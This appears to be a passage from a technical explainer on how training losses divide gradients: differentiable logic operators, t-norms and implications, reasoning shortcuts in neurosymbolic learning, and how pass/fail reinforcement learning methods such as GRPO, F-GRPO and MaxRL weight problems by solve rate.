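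DiscoPOP still scored 7.92 out of 10 on the conversation test used in the search, compared with 7.89 for DPO, but it did slightly worse than DPO on a separate summarization test. Training also had trouble converging when β was at most 0.01 or at least 2.5. At β = 0.01, a model meant to write positive film reviews kept writing mostly negative ones, possibly because training was stuck on the wrong side of the hump.

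## What does a model learn when logical rules become penalties?

A logical rule joins several judgments with "and", "or", "not" or "if", so its surrogate must also divide the gradient among them. The division matters because a model can usually satisfy a rule in more than one way. Given a white bird, a model can satisfy the rule "if it is a raven, then it is black" by classifying the bird as black or as not a raven.

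Methods for turning logical rules into penalties come mainly from neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The network gives each basic statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and fixed formulas combine these into a truth value for the whole rule. Training then raises that value. This step needs no labels, so developers can use rules to train networks on unlabeled data.

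### Three versions of "and"

In any t-norm, or soft "and", combining a with 1 must give a, the order and grouping of the statements must not matter, and the result must never fall when one of the values rises. Three t-norms are especially common:

- Gödel: min(a, b)
- Product: a × b
- Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1)

All three agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but their gradients differ. For example, the earlier rule requires a valid invoice to have a date and a signature. A model might give these conditions truth values of 0.9 and 0.2 on one invoice, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another.

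| Function | Truth at 0.9 and 0.2 | Push on date, signature | Truth at 0.3 and 0.2 | Push on date, signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0, 1 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Logarithm of the product | −1.71 | 1.1, 5 | −2.81 | 3.3, 5 |

The Gödel t-norm gives a gradient only to the condition with the lowest truth value, so the date on the second invoice gets none even though its value is also low. The product t-norm multiplies each condition's gradient by the other's truth value, so both gradients are weak when both conditions are false. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) criticize this as a poor learning strategy in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives both conditions the same gradient when their truth values sum to more than 1, but no gradient when the sum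 is below 1.

Taking the logarithm of the product removes its weakness, because the slopes for the two conditions become 1/a and 1/b, and neither depends on the other condition.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, compared t-norms by training a network on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. The network recognized single digits with 91.7% accuracy using the product t-norm, 87.5% using Łukasiewicz and 82.9% using Gödel. A second version of the product t-norm, which computed the same function through logarithms for numerical stability, reached 90.5%, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence that one t-norm is better than another.

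### Rules about every example

"For all" joins many statements with "and", so small differences between t-norms become large. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 examples and holds to degree 0.99 for each.

| Function | Truth of "for all" | Push on each example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | 0.99 | 1 on the lowest example, 0 on the others |
| Product | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the product | −10.05 | 1.01 |

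With 1,000 examples, the Łukasiewicz gradient is zero unless the average truth value exceeds 0.999. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that it is nonzero for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, where n is the number of examples, or half of the inputs for two examples and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

The product's gradient equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the rule's overall truth value, here 0.00004, so it points in the same direction but is much smaller. The logarithm of the product is the sum of log(truth value) over the examples. This sum is the log-likelihood of a data set in which every example is labeled "true", so maximizing it is the same as minimizing cross-entropy.

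The rule's exceptions therefore get the largest weights, as mislabeled examples do under logistic loss. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven covered in red paint. If a model correctly recognized this raven as red, its entire gradient under the minimum would come from that one example.

Logic tensor networks, introduced by Serafini and Garcez in 2016, are a widely used framework for such rules. A neural network computes each property or relation, a variable stands for a batch of examples, and training maximizes the combined truth of all the rules. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, point out that summing logarithms gives more weight to rules that cover more examples. One of their tasks was to divide 801 cancer samples into five clusters. The rule that every sample belongs to some cluster has 801 terms, while the rule that every cluster contains some sample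 has five, so the first has about 160 times the total weight.

Badreddine and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms instead of adding them, and found this crucial for reaching good solutions. But averaging changes the meaning of "for all". If a rule is completely true for 800 of 801 samples and has a truth value of 0.01 for the other, its overall truth value is still 0.994.

### DL2 and semantic loss

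Many rules compare numbers, and fuzzy logic has no standard formula for these comparisons. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics"), which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how badly a model violates a comparison. The penalty for x ≤ y is max(x − y, 0). DL2 adds the penalties when comparisons are joined by "and" and multiplies them when they are joined by "or".

Suppose the invoice's date and signature must each have a probability of at least 0.95, and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The penalties are 0.05 and 0.75, which total 0.80. As with hinge loss, each condition has a slope of 1 until its probability reaches 0.95 and a slope of 0 afterwards. If either condition were enough, the penalties would be multiplied instead, giving 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The slope would then be 0.75 for the date and 0.05 for the signature, so training would mainly improve the condition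 that is already closer to its target.

DL2 penalties depend on the units of the quantities being compared. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the penalty for 21 ≤ 20 is 1, while the penalty for 21,000 ≤ 20,000 is 1,000. For fuzzy logics, they divide the violation by roughly the sum of the two numbers, which makes the violations in these two examples almost equal.

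Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats truth values as probabilities. It assumes each statement is independently true with the probability the model gives it, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. For the first invoice this is −log(0.9 × 0.2) = 1.71, the same penalty as with the logarithm of the product.

Semantic loss and fuzzy logic differ when a statement occurs more than once in a rule. If A has a probability of 0.5, then "A or A" also has a probability of 0.5, which is the value semantic loss uses. The fuzzy "or" based on the product, a + b − ab, gives 0.75, and the Łukasiewicz version, min(1, a + b), gives 1. Semantic loss takes more computation because it depends on the possible combinations of true and false, and 30 statements have over a billion. Developers avoid listing them all by first compiling the rule into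 a compact form, but this can also take too much computation for large problems.

### The raven problem

Let a be the truth value of "this is a raven" and b that of "this is black". The Reichenbach implication, which is based on the product, gives the rule "if raven, then black" a truth value of

1 − a + ab.

Its slope is a with respect to b, and −(1 − b) with respect to a. Training therefore pushes "black" up with a strength of a, and "raven" down with a strength of 1 − b. The downward push on "raven" is the stronger of the two whenever a + b is below 1.

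A green apple might have values of 0.05 for "raven" and 0.1 for "black". The push toward "black" is then 0.05 and the push against "raven" is 0.9, or 18 times as strong. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so pushes against "raven" make up most of the total, as they would in a batch of 990 such objects and 10 ravens with values of 0.8 for "raven" and 0.6 for "black".

| Objects | Total push against "raven" | Total push toward "black" |
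|---|---|---|
| 990 non-black objects of other kinds | 891 | 49.5 |
| 10 ravens | 4 | 8 |

Denying that objects are ravens accounts for 94% of the total, or 87% when measured on the model's scores, if sigmoids produce the values. Almost all of this denial is correct because the objects are not ravens. But 86% of the push toward "black" applies to objects that are not black.

Even an object that the model first considers a likely raven can end up classified as something else. If gradient ascent directly adjusts the scores for "raven" (a) and "black" (b) in small steps, a² − (1 − b)² stays constant. Starting from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", "black" rises to 1 while "raven" falls to 0.33. If "black" starts at 0.3 instead, "raven" falls to 0, which makes the rule completely true without teaching the model anything about the color of ravens.

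Semantic loss has the same problem, because 1 − a + ab is also the probability that the rule holds if the two statements are independent. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) illustrates the problem with a parable in which a learning system recognizes a white raven, but its teachers, who know that ravens are black, tell it the bird is not a raven.

Other forms of implication divide the gradient differently between "raven" and "black". The table compares a probable non-raven ("raven" 0.1, "black" 0.05) with a probable white raven ("raven" 0.9, "black" 0.2).

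| Implication | Formula | Non-raven: toward "black", against "raven" | White raven: toward "black", against "raven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.1, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 10, 5 | 1.1, 0.2 |

The Gödel implication never lowers the model's confidence in "raven", so it pushes an object that probably isn't a raven toward "black" at full strength. The Goguen implication pushes this object toward "black" about nine times as hard as it pushes the white raven.

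Van Krieken and colleagues proposed sigmoidal implications to reduce the influence of clear cases. They pass the rule's truth value through a sigmoid centered on 0.5 and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. With their preferred steepness of 9, this multiplies both pushes by 2.3 when the truth value is 0.5 and by 0.1 when it is 0 or 1. For the green apple, the push against "raven" falls from 0.9 to 0.13. For a bird with values of 0.8 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black", the push toward "black" rises from 0.8 to 1.7 and the push against "raven" from 0.7 to 1.5. Uncertain objects therefore count for more than clear ones, but the ratio between the two pushes on any one object stays the same.

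### Is denial harmful?

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. Under their rules, for example, two images of a zero show the same digit, and if one image is a zero and a second image shows the same digit, the second is also a zero. Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. The table compares implications while keeping the other operators fixed. "Premise" means the part of a rule after "if", and "conclusion" means the part after "then".

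| Implication | Accuracy | Share of push on the conclusion | Correct pushes on the conclusion | Correct denials of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 96.3% | 14% | 53% | 96% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | none |

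The implications that mostly pushed the conclusion toward true did worse than having no rules. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz implications push the conclusion in the same way, but only Łukasiewicz also denies the premise, pushing it toward false, and it was 5.5 points more accurate. Denial therefore helped here, and van Krieken and colleagues recommend using it. The share of correct denials was high, but random denials would also usually be correct, because two random digits are both zeros only about 1% of the time. Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that only a share above 99% is certain to beat random guessing.

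With the Adam optimizer, the sigmoidal implication was no better than the ordinary one, but it reached 97.3% with plain gradient descent. Combining these rules with others about digits that add up to 9 gave 98.0%, the best result. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that another method for partly labeled data had reached 98.9% with only 100 labels.

The best version of "and" depended on where it appeared in a rule. In "for all", which joins a whole batch of statements, the logarithm of the product gave 96.3%, the minimum 86.6% and Łukasiewicz 78.2%. When the researchers varied "and" and "or" inside the rules about sums, Łukasiewicz reached 97.0%, while the product and the minimum both fell to about 20%. The Łukasiewicz version is much less likely to have a zero gradient when it joins two statements than when it joins a whole batch.

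### How the weight of a rule affects comparisons

Developers usually add a rule's penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × rule penalty.

Flinkow and colleagues (2023) compared logics on three image collections, using only part of each data set and making 10% of the labels wrong. For Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), the rules concerned similar classes. For example, a network that gives "car" a probability of at least 0.1 must give "truck" at least as high a probability as "dog". For each logic, they tried 15 values of λ between 0 and 10 and chose the one with the best combination of accuracy and rule satisfaction.

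| Logic | Fashion-MNIST: λ | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | CIFAR-10: λ | Accuracy | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | | 77.6% | 84.3% | | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 0.6 | 77.9% | 89.2% | 0.4 | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.8 | 75.4% | 80.6% | 0.6 | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | 76.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 0.8 | 77.1% | 93.6% | 0.8 | 78.3% | 80.9% |
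| Gödel | 3 | 63.5% | 91.3% | 1.2 | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| Goguen | 3 | 67.3% | 95.5% | 10 | 74.8% | 88.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | 4 | 64.6% | 97.3% | 6 | 76.1% | 87.8% |

Models trained with the Reichenbach implications satisfied the rule much more often than the baseline, with little loss of accuracy. The Łukasiewicz model satisfied it even more often on Fashion-MNIST but lost 13 points of accuracy. Its λ was also five times as large, so the table does not show how much of the difference came from the logic and how much from the weight.

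Flinkow and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen λ can make the Gödel implication, which should do badly, beat the logics that should do best. The results did not change steadily with λ, and short training runs did not reliably predict the best value for longer ones. The same λ produces different gradients in different logics, so comparing them at one λ is like comparing DPO and IPO at a single β.

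The third collection, GTSRB, consists of German traffic signs. Its rule required the total probability of each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, to be close to 0 or 1. This tested each logic's version of "and" instead of its version of implication. A network trained without the rule satisfied it 50.0% of the time. All five logics raised this to between 74.2% and 78.4%, but accuracy fell from 89.9% to between 85.3% and 88.4%. DL2 had the best balance between satisfying the rule and accuracy, but the differences were small.

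In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) revised the experiments to make the comparison fairer. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of scale by setting λ in proportion to the size of the ordinary loss's gradient divided by the size of the rule's gradient, so that the rule contributes a similar share of the update under every logic.

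### Logical laws and useful gradients

A developer might want "and" to have three properties:

- Idempotence: "A and A" has the same truth value as A.
- Associativity: the grouping of statements makes no difference.
- Shadow-lifting: raising the truth value of any statement raises that of the whole, so every statement has a gradient.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" operation on real numbers can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting all at once. Associativity makes "A and (A and B)" equal to "(A and A) and B", which idempotence reduces to "A and B". So combining A with "A and B" gives the same value as combining A with B. If the operation always rises when its second input rises, "A and B" must therefore equal B. Raising A then has no effect, which contradicts shadow-lifting.

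Each version of "and" therefore lacks at least one property. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. The product lacks idempotence, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and when the penalty uses the product's logarithm, writing a condition twice doubles its weight. An average of two values lacks associativity, since combining 1, 0 and 0 gives 0.25 if the first two are averaged first and 0.5 if the last two are.

Logically equivalent rules can also produce different gradients, so the way a developer writes a rule can affect what the model learns from it. To work with logarithms, Badreddine and colleagues use the product for "and" but the maximum for "or", which they smooth during training. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.5, "not (A and B)" has a truth value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the equivalent "not A or not B" has a value of max(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5.

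Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used a computer proof system to check seven logics and found that none had all the desirable properties. Van Krieken and colleagues found that the product was the only t-norm that worked well when used throughout a rule. Their best results came from mixing operators based on different t-norms, but such mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws.

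The 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues proposes a logic that gives up idempotence but keeps most other laws. It works with penalties a and b, where lower values are truer, and one of its versions of "and" is

(1/p) × log(exp(pa) + exp(pb)).

With penalties of 1 and 3 and p = 1, the combined penalty is 3.13 and the slopes are 0.12 and 0.88, so both conditions receive some gradient. With p = 10, the combined penalty is almost exactly 3, the larger of the two, but the slope for the smaller one is about two billionths. Combining a penalty of 1 with itself gives 1.69 at p = 1 and 1.07 at p = 10. Raising p therefore brings the operation closer to idempotence but concentrates the gradient on the condition with the largest penalty.

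Flinkow and colleagues tested the trained networks with a verifier, a program that proves whether any small change to an input can break a rule. On Fashion-MNIST, one rule required any mistake to stay within a broad group such as footwear. The verifier confirmed that this rule held for 97.4% of test images with the new logic and 31.0% with DL2. For robust classification of handwritten digits, the figures were 46.0% and at most 10.4%, and the fuzzy logics scored zero. The 46.0% result had a spread of 23.2 points, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

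### Reasoning shortcuts

A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules with the wrong concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both mean the car should stop, so the model decides correctly in training, but it may fail on another task that uses the same concepts.

Takemura and Inoue tested a shortcut in which a network satisfies a rule by making its condition false. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize sixes, or by failing to classify rotated sixes as nines.

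| Method | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | Upright 6 read as 6 | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Logic tensor networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% | 87.2% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% | 87.6% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

With semantic loss, the network always satisfied the rule but never recognized a 6. Denial did less damage in van Krieken and colleagues' experiments, probably because their network had some labeled examples of every digit. In this experiment, the rule was the only source of information about 6s.

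Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. NeurASP has the same kind of link but failed, while DeepStochLog, which works with probabilities, did best. When the researchers hid the nines instead, their method recognized 65.6% of them and DeepStochLog recognized 96.2%.

Some shortcuts exist because the rules allow more than one reading of the inputs. In another test, the network saw only pairs of digits from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If it reads every 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, the last two sums become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, which are also correct. It could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6.

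No choice of surrogate can identify the intended reading, because all three readings satisfy even the original yes-or-no judgment. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that every such shortcut is an optimum of the training objective, so ordinary gradient training cannot escape it.

The remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to add information. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, if every pair of digits adds up to 3, replacing each digit d with 3 − d leaves every sum correct. The paper describes a program that searches for such substitutions before training and another that adds rules until none remain.

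Even when the rules are unambiguous, a model can still fail to learn the correct reading because of the training method. In the test with four sums, adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. With that addition, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 97.4% for NeurASP and from 41.1% to 68.3% for Takemura and Inoue's method. Semantic loss and logic tensor networks stayed at 19.1%, about what a network would get by giving every image the same label.

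### Logical consistency in language

Rules can also make a language model's predictions more consistent. Van Krieken and colleagues describe work by Minervini and Riedel (2018) on models that classify how two sentences are related. Their method, which uses the Łukasiewicz implication, searches for artificial examples that violate the rules and applies the rule penalty to those, skipping cases where the rules already hold.

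The raven problem applies here too. Suppose a model gives "a whale is a mammal" a probability of 0.6 and "a whale is warm-blooded" a probability of 0.3, and a developer adds the rule that the first implies the second. If training adjusts the two probabilities directly, the Łukasiewicz implication lowers the first and raises the second until both are 0.45. The rule then has a truth value of 1, although the model gives both true statements a probability below one half. Under the Reichenbach implication, the probability that a whale is a mammal falls to 0. Both results would improve the model's score on a consistency test.

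The outcome changes if the developer also trains the model on the premise, that whales are mammals. With log loss for both this fact and the Reichenbach rule, the fact pushes the first probability up with a strength of 1.67 and the rule pushes it down with a strength of 1.21, so the net push is upward. The combined loss reaches zero only when both probabilities are 1.

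## Which problems does pass/fail reinforcement learning attend to?

Pass/fail reinforcement learning divides the gradient among the problems in the training set, much as the penalty for a logical rule divides it among the rule's statements. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the problem is easy or hard, but the training algorithm turns these rewards into gradient weights that depend on how often the model already solves each problem.

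### Objectives as functions of the solve rate

As Davis and Recht showed, popular algorithms maximize different increasing functions of the solve rate p. To derive these functions, suppose an algorithm samples M answers to a problem and gives each one a weight that depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other answers are correct. Adding the same amount to the weights of correct and incorrect answers doesn't change the average update, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers. Only the difference between the two weights matters, so the average update is

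multiplier × gradient of p,

where the multiplier is that difference, averaged over the possible results of the other answers. The multiplier depends only on p, so it is the slope of some function h(p), and the algorithm maximizes h.

REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and an incorrect one a weight of 0. The multiplier is always 1 and h(p) is p, so REINFORCE maximizes the average solve rate.

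Rejection sampling trains only on the correct answers and averages over them. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the training program divides the sum of their gradients by 4 instead of 16, so the update is four times as large as under REINFORCE. In general, the update is larger by a factor close to 1/p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, and 1/p is the slope of log p.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets a weight of 2.65 and each incorrect one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets 0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65. A group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect produces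 no update. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the multiplier 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

The table gives the multipliers for large groups. The "total push" is the multiplier times the slope of p, which is p(1 − p) when p is the sigmoid of a single score.

| Method | h(p) | Multiplier at p = 0.05 | at 0.5 | at 0.95 | Total push at p = 0.05 | at 0.5 | at 0.95 |
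|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| GRPO with variance in place of standard deviation | log-odds | 21 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods' multipliers are closer together when groups are small. With eight answers per problem, the multiplier at a solve rate of 0.05 is 6.7 for rejection sampling instead of 20, and about 2.5 for GRPO instead of 4.6. At this solve rate, 66% of such groups contain no correct answer, so they contribute nothing. For rejection sampling, the exact multiplier is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which never exceeds the group size M.

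Davis and Recht also show how to work backward from a chosen h to the two weights. The developer sets the difference between the weights equal to the slope of h at the share of the other answers in the group that are correct. As the group grows, the algorithm's actual objective approaches h.

### Where GRPO pushes hardest

Published descriptions of GRPO appear to conflict. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the weight GRPO gives a problem rises as the solve rate approaches 1, so it favors very easy problems. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *MCPO* that the weight peaks at a solve rate of 0.5, so GRPO neglects problems the model has almost learned.

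Both descriptions are correct. Tajwar and colleagues describe the multiplier, which is largest when p is near 0 or 1, while Liao and colleagues describe the total push, √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5. When p is 0.05 or 0.95, its gradient is about a fifth as large as at 0.5, but GRPO's multiplier is only 2.3 times larger, so it makes up for only part of the difference.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor without assuming a single score. The gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average direction that makes correct answers more likely and the average direction that makes incorrect answers more likely. A problem that the model always or never solves therefore has no gradient, whatever the algorithm.

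Suppose a training set has 60 problems with a solve rate of 0.05, 20 with 0.5 and 20 with 0.95. The 60 hard problems supply 32% of the total push under REINFORCE, 48% under GRPO and 84% under rejection sampling with large groups. Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The objective is then the solve rate p again, and the hard problems' share falls back to 32%.

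Davis and Recht's argument that the choice of function matters little applies only if the model can solve every problem and trains until it does.

### How rare correct solutions disappear

The solve rate adds up the probabilities of all correct answers, so it can rise while one of them disappears. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group of samples produces an update but contains no example of a particular rare solution. If μ is the solve rate, τ the probability of the rare solution and N the number of samples, this probability is

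(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the probability that no sample is the rare solution. The other two terms remove the groups that cause no update because their samples are all correct or all incorrect.

For a problem with a solve rate of 0.5 and a rare solution at 0.02, the results are:

| Samples per group | Probability of an update | Probability of an update without the rare solution |
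|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 128 | almost 1 | 0.08 |

Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 128 usually include the rare solution. The risk of an update without the rare solution is highest in between, peaking at 0.86 for groups of six. But this risk is per group, and smaller groups mean more groups for the same number of samples. For example, 128 samples would make 64 groups of two, about 31 of which would produce an update without the rare solution, or 16 groups of eight, about 13 or 14 of which would. Groups of two are therefore safer only if the developer trains on the same number of groups regardless of their size, and then the model also changes less.

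If a solution is missing from the sampled group, the update can make that solution less likely. Plyusov and colleagues analyze a simplified model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, each with its own score. The update changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and a baseline. Answers that were not sampled get a reward of zero. Suppose a common correct answer has a probability of 0.48, a rare correct one 0.02 and a wrong one 0.5, and the group contains only the common answer and the wrong one. The baseline is then 0.48. After one large step (a step size of 1), the solve rate rises from 50% to 62%, but the rare answer's probability falls from 2% to 1.9%. If the update used the exact average over all possible samples, both correct answers would become more likely, although the common one would grow about 13 times as fast relative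 to its starting probability.

Their simulation of this process had 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose for every group size, but with groups of intermediate size, most correct answers lost probability while a few gained it. With 131,072 samples per group, almost no correct answers lost probability.

### Reducing the weight of easy groups

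F-GRPO multiplies each group's weights by

(1 − share of correct answers)^γ,

a factor modeled on focal loss. With γ = 0.5, a group with one correct answer out of eight keeps 94% of its weight, while a group with seven keeps 35%. The factor can't identify rare solutions. It only weakens updates from groups with many correct answers, where further training would mostly reinforce what the model already does. It also moves the peak of GRPO's total push from a solve rate of 0.5 to 1/3, or to 1/4 with γ = 1.

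Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Method | Samples per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
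| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |

Under GRPO, pass@256 falls and then partly recovers as group size increases, as the formula suggests. F-GRPO raises pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3, which is about the level before training, so here it prevents a loss but does not expand the set of problems the model can solve.

Much of this gain comes from smaller updates. F-GRPO shrinks the average update, and lowering GRPO's learning rate to match recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points on its own. The evidence for the weighting itself is stronger on tests unlike the training problems, where pass@256 was 55.9 with GRPO, 57.9 with GRPO at the lower learning rate and 63.3 with F-GRPO. All three were below the 70.7 measured before training. Differential smoothing, a rival method, scored higher than F-GRPO on pass@256 in mathematics (73.8) but lower on pass@1 (37.7).

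F-GRPO's weighting also raised pass@256 on the mathematics tests in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. The average gain was 3.9 points, and pass@1 did not fall.

A model's pass@256 can fall without the model losing alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model to find the shortest path through mazes that each had exactly one path counted as correct. Pass@k still fell during training with GRPO, so the model must have become less able to solve some mazes. F-GRPO reduced this loss too. Depending on group size, pass@256 ended between 75.9 and 96.5, compared with 67.3 to 76.9 for GRPO.

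### MaxRL and pass@k

Tajwar and colleagues argue that the natural objective for pass/fail training is log p, where p is the solve rate. Ordinary classifiers maximize the log-probability of the correct label, and log p applies the same principle when the model has to generate an answer before software can check it. They call their method maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL).

The logarithm has a direct link to pass@k. For a problem with solve rate p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and

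log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

For a problem with solve rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. The pass@k term in this sum equals (1 − p)^(k − 1) times the gradient of p. At a solve rate of 0.05, these multipliers are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on, which add up to 1/p, or 20. At a solve rate of 0.95, they are 1, 0.05, 0.0025 and so on, so almost all of the gradient comes from pass@1. REINFORCE uses only the pass@1 term at every solve rate.

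A group of N samples can include only the first N terms of the sum for log p. Tajwar and colleagues proved that averaging over the correct answers, as rejection sampling does, gives exactly the gradient of this shortened sum. Extra samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise, whereas under REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a hard group with one correct answer out of eight, MaxRL gives the correct answer a weight of 7 and each incorrect one −1. In an easy group with seven correct, each correct answer gets 0.14 and the incorrect one −1. The correct answers' weights add up to 7 in the hard group and 1 in the easy group. Under GRPO, they add up to 2.65 in both.

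Image classification allowed a direct comparison with ordinary cross-entropy training. Tajwar and colleagues had a network guess the class of each ImageNet photograph and rewarded only correct guesses. REINFORCE made little progress from the low initial solve rates, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy.

The advantage persisted in mazes and mathematics. On a stream of new mazes, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze beat GRPO with 128. When a small model trained repeatedly on the same school mathematics problems, GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 and kept more of its pass@k. In larger tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL had better pass@k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as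 many samples as MaxRL to solve the same share of problems, provided a perfect checker picked out the correct answers.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards by treating every possible threshold as a separate pass/fail check. On a task that rewarded faster versions of a program, models trained with GRPO ended up copying the original program. With the new objective, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast.

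### The cost of chasing hard problems

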